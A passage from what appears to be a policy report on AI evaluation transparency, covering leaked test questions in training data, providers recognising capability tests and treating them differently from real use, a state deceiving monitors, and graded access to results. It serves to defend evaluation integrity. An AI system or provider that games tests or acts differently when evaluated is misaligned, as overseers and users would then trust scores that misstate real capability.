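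The ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms, gave five the same rating, and was slightly more cautious about the other two. The ratings also assume a cooperative provider. Ansari found no mechanism that would work adequately against a state that runs its own AI service and wants to deceive the monitors.

### Leaked and recognised tests

Every test sent to a hosted service gives the provider a copy of the questions. If those questions enter the training data, later scores may rise without the system becoming more capable. Under the EU Code, providers promise not to train on independent evaluators' tests without permission. An ordinary operator would need a similar promise in its contract.

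A publisher can also replace some tasks each time and compare the scores on old and new ones. If both come from the same source, much higher scores on the old tasks suggest that those tasks have leaked. With 300 old tasks, 100 new ones and a success rate near 70%, a gap of less than about 10 points could plausibly be due to chance. Combining the results of several reports lets the publisher detect smaller gaps.

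Outsiders can't check whether the questions in a secret test are fair. Publishing tasks after retiring them is a reasonable compromise, because readers can then examine last year's test while this year's stays private.

Providers can treat capability tests differently from ordinary requests, as they can with audits of an endpoint. Evaluators with special access are particularly easy to recognise. They need that access to study a model without its safeguards, but they can test the ordinary product through paid accounts, with requests that resemble real use. If the results from these accounts are consistently worse than the published ones, the provider should have to explain the difference. A determined provider could still cheat, but this would make it harder.

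### Who should see what

Full public reporting would let anyone check the calculations, compare providers or notice that an awkward result has disappeared. For capabilities such as breaking into networks, attackers would also learn which service is best, how much they need to spend and which scaffold works. Publishing enough detail for others to reproduce these results easily would also make them easy to misuse.

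That objection is weak for most of what users want to know. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a service makes more mistakes with scanned invoices than it did in July. Publishers could therefore make results on ordinary work public by default and restrict access only when a capability is dangerous or a test must stay secret.

| Reader | What a graded system could provide |
|---|---|
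| Users | Success on common kinds of task at the product's default settings, the test date, recent changes and important gaps |
| Operators | The same results for several configurations, with costs, results by type of task, and advance notice of changes |
| Independent assessors | All results, including dangerous capabilities, with elicitation methods, raw answers and access to versions with fewer safeguards |

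The EU Code already separates what the AI Office sees from what the public sees, but it doesn't require anything like the first row. That row would also be among the easiest to provide, since it needs no special access or dangerous tests.

Graded access makes it easier for providers to hide embarrassing results by calling them sensitive. To limit this, providers could publish a complete list of the tests they ran, including the names and dates of those whose results they withhold. Independent assessors could then confirm that the list is complete and that there is a good reason for each withheld result. Users would still have to trust the assessors, but would no longer depend entirely on the provider.
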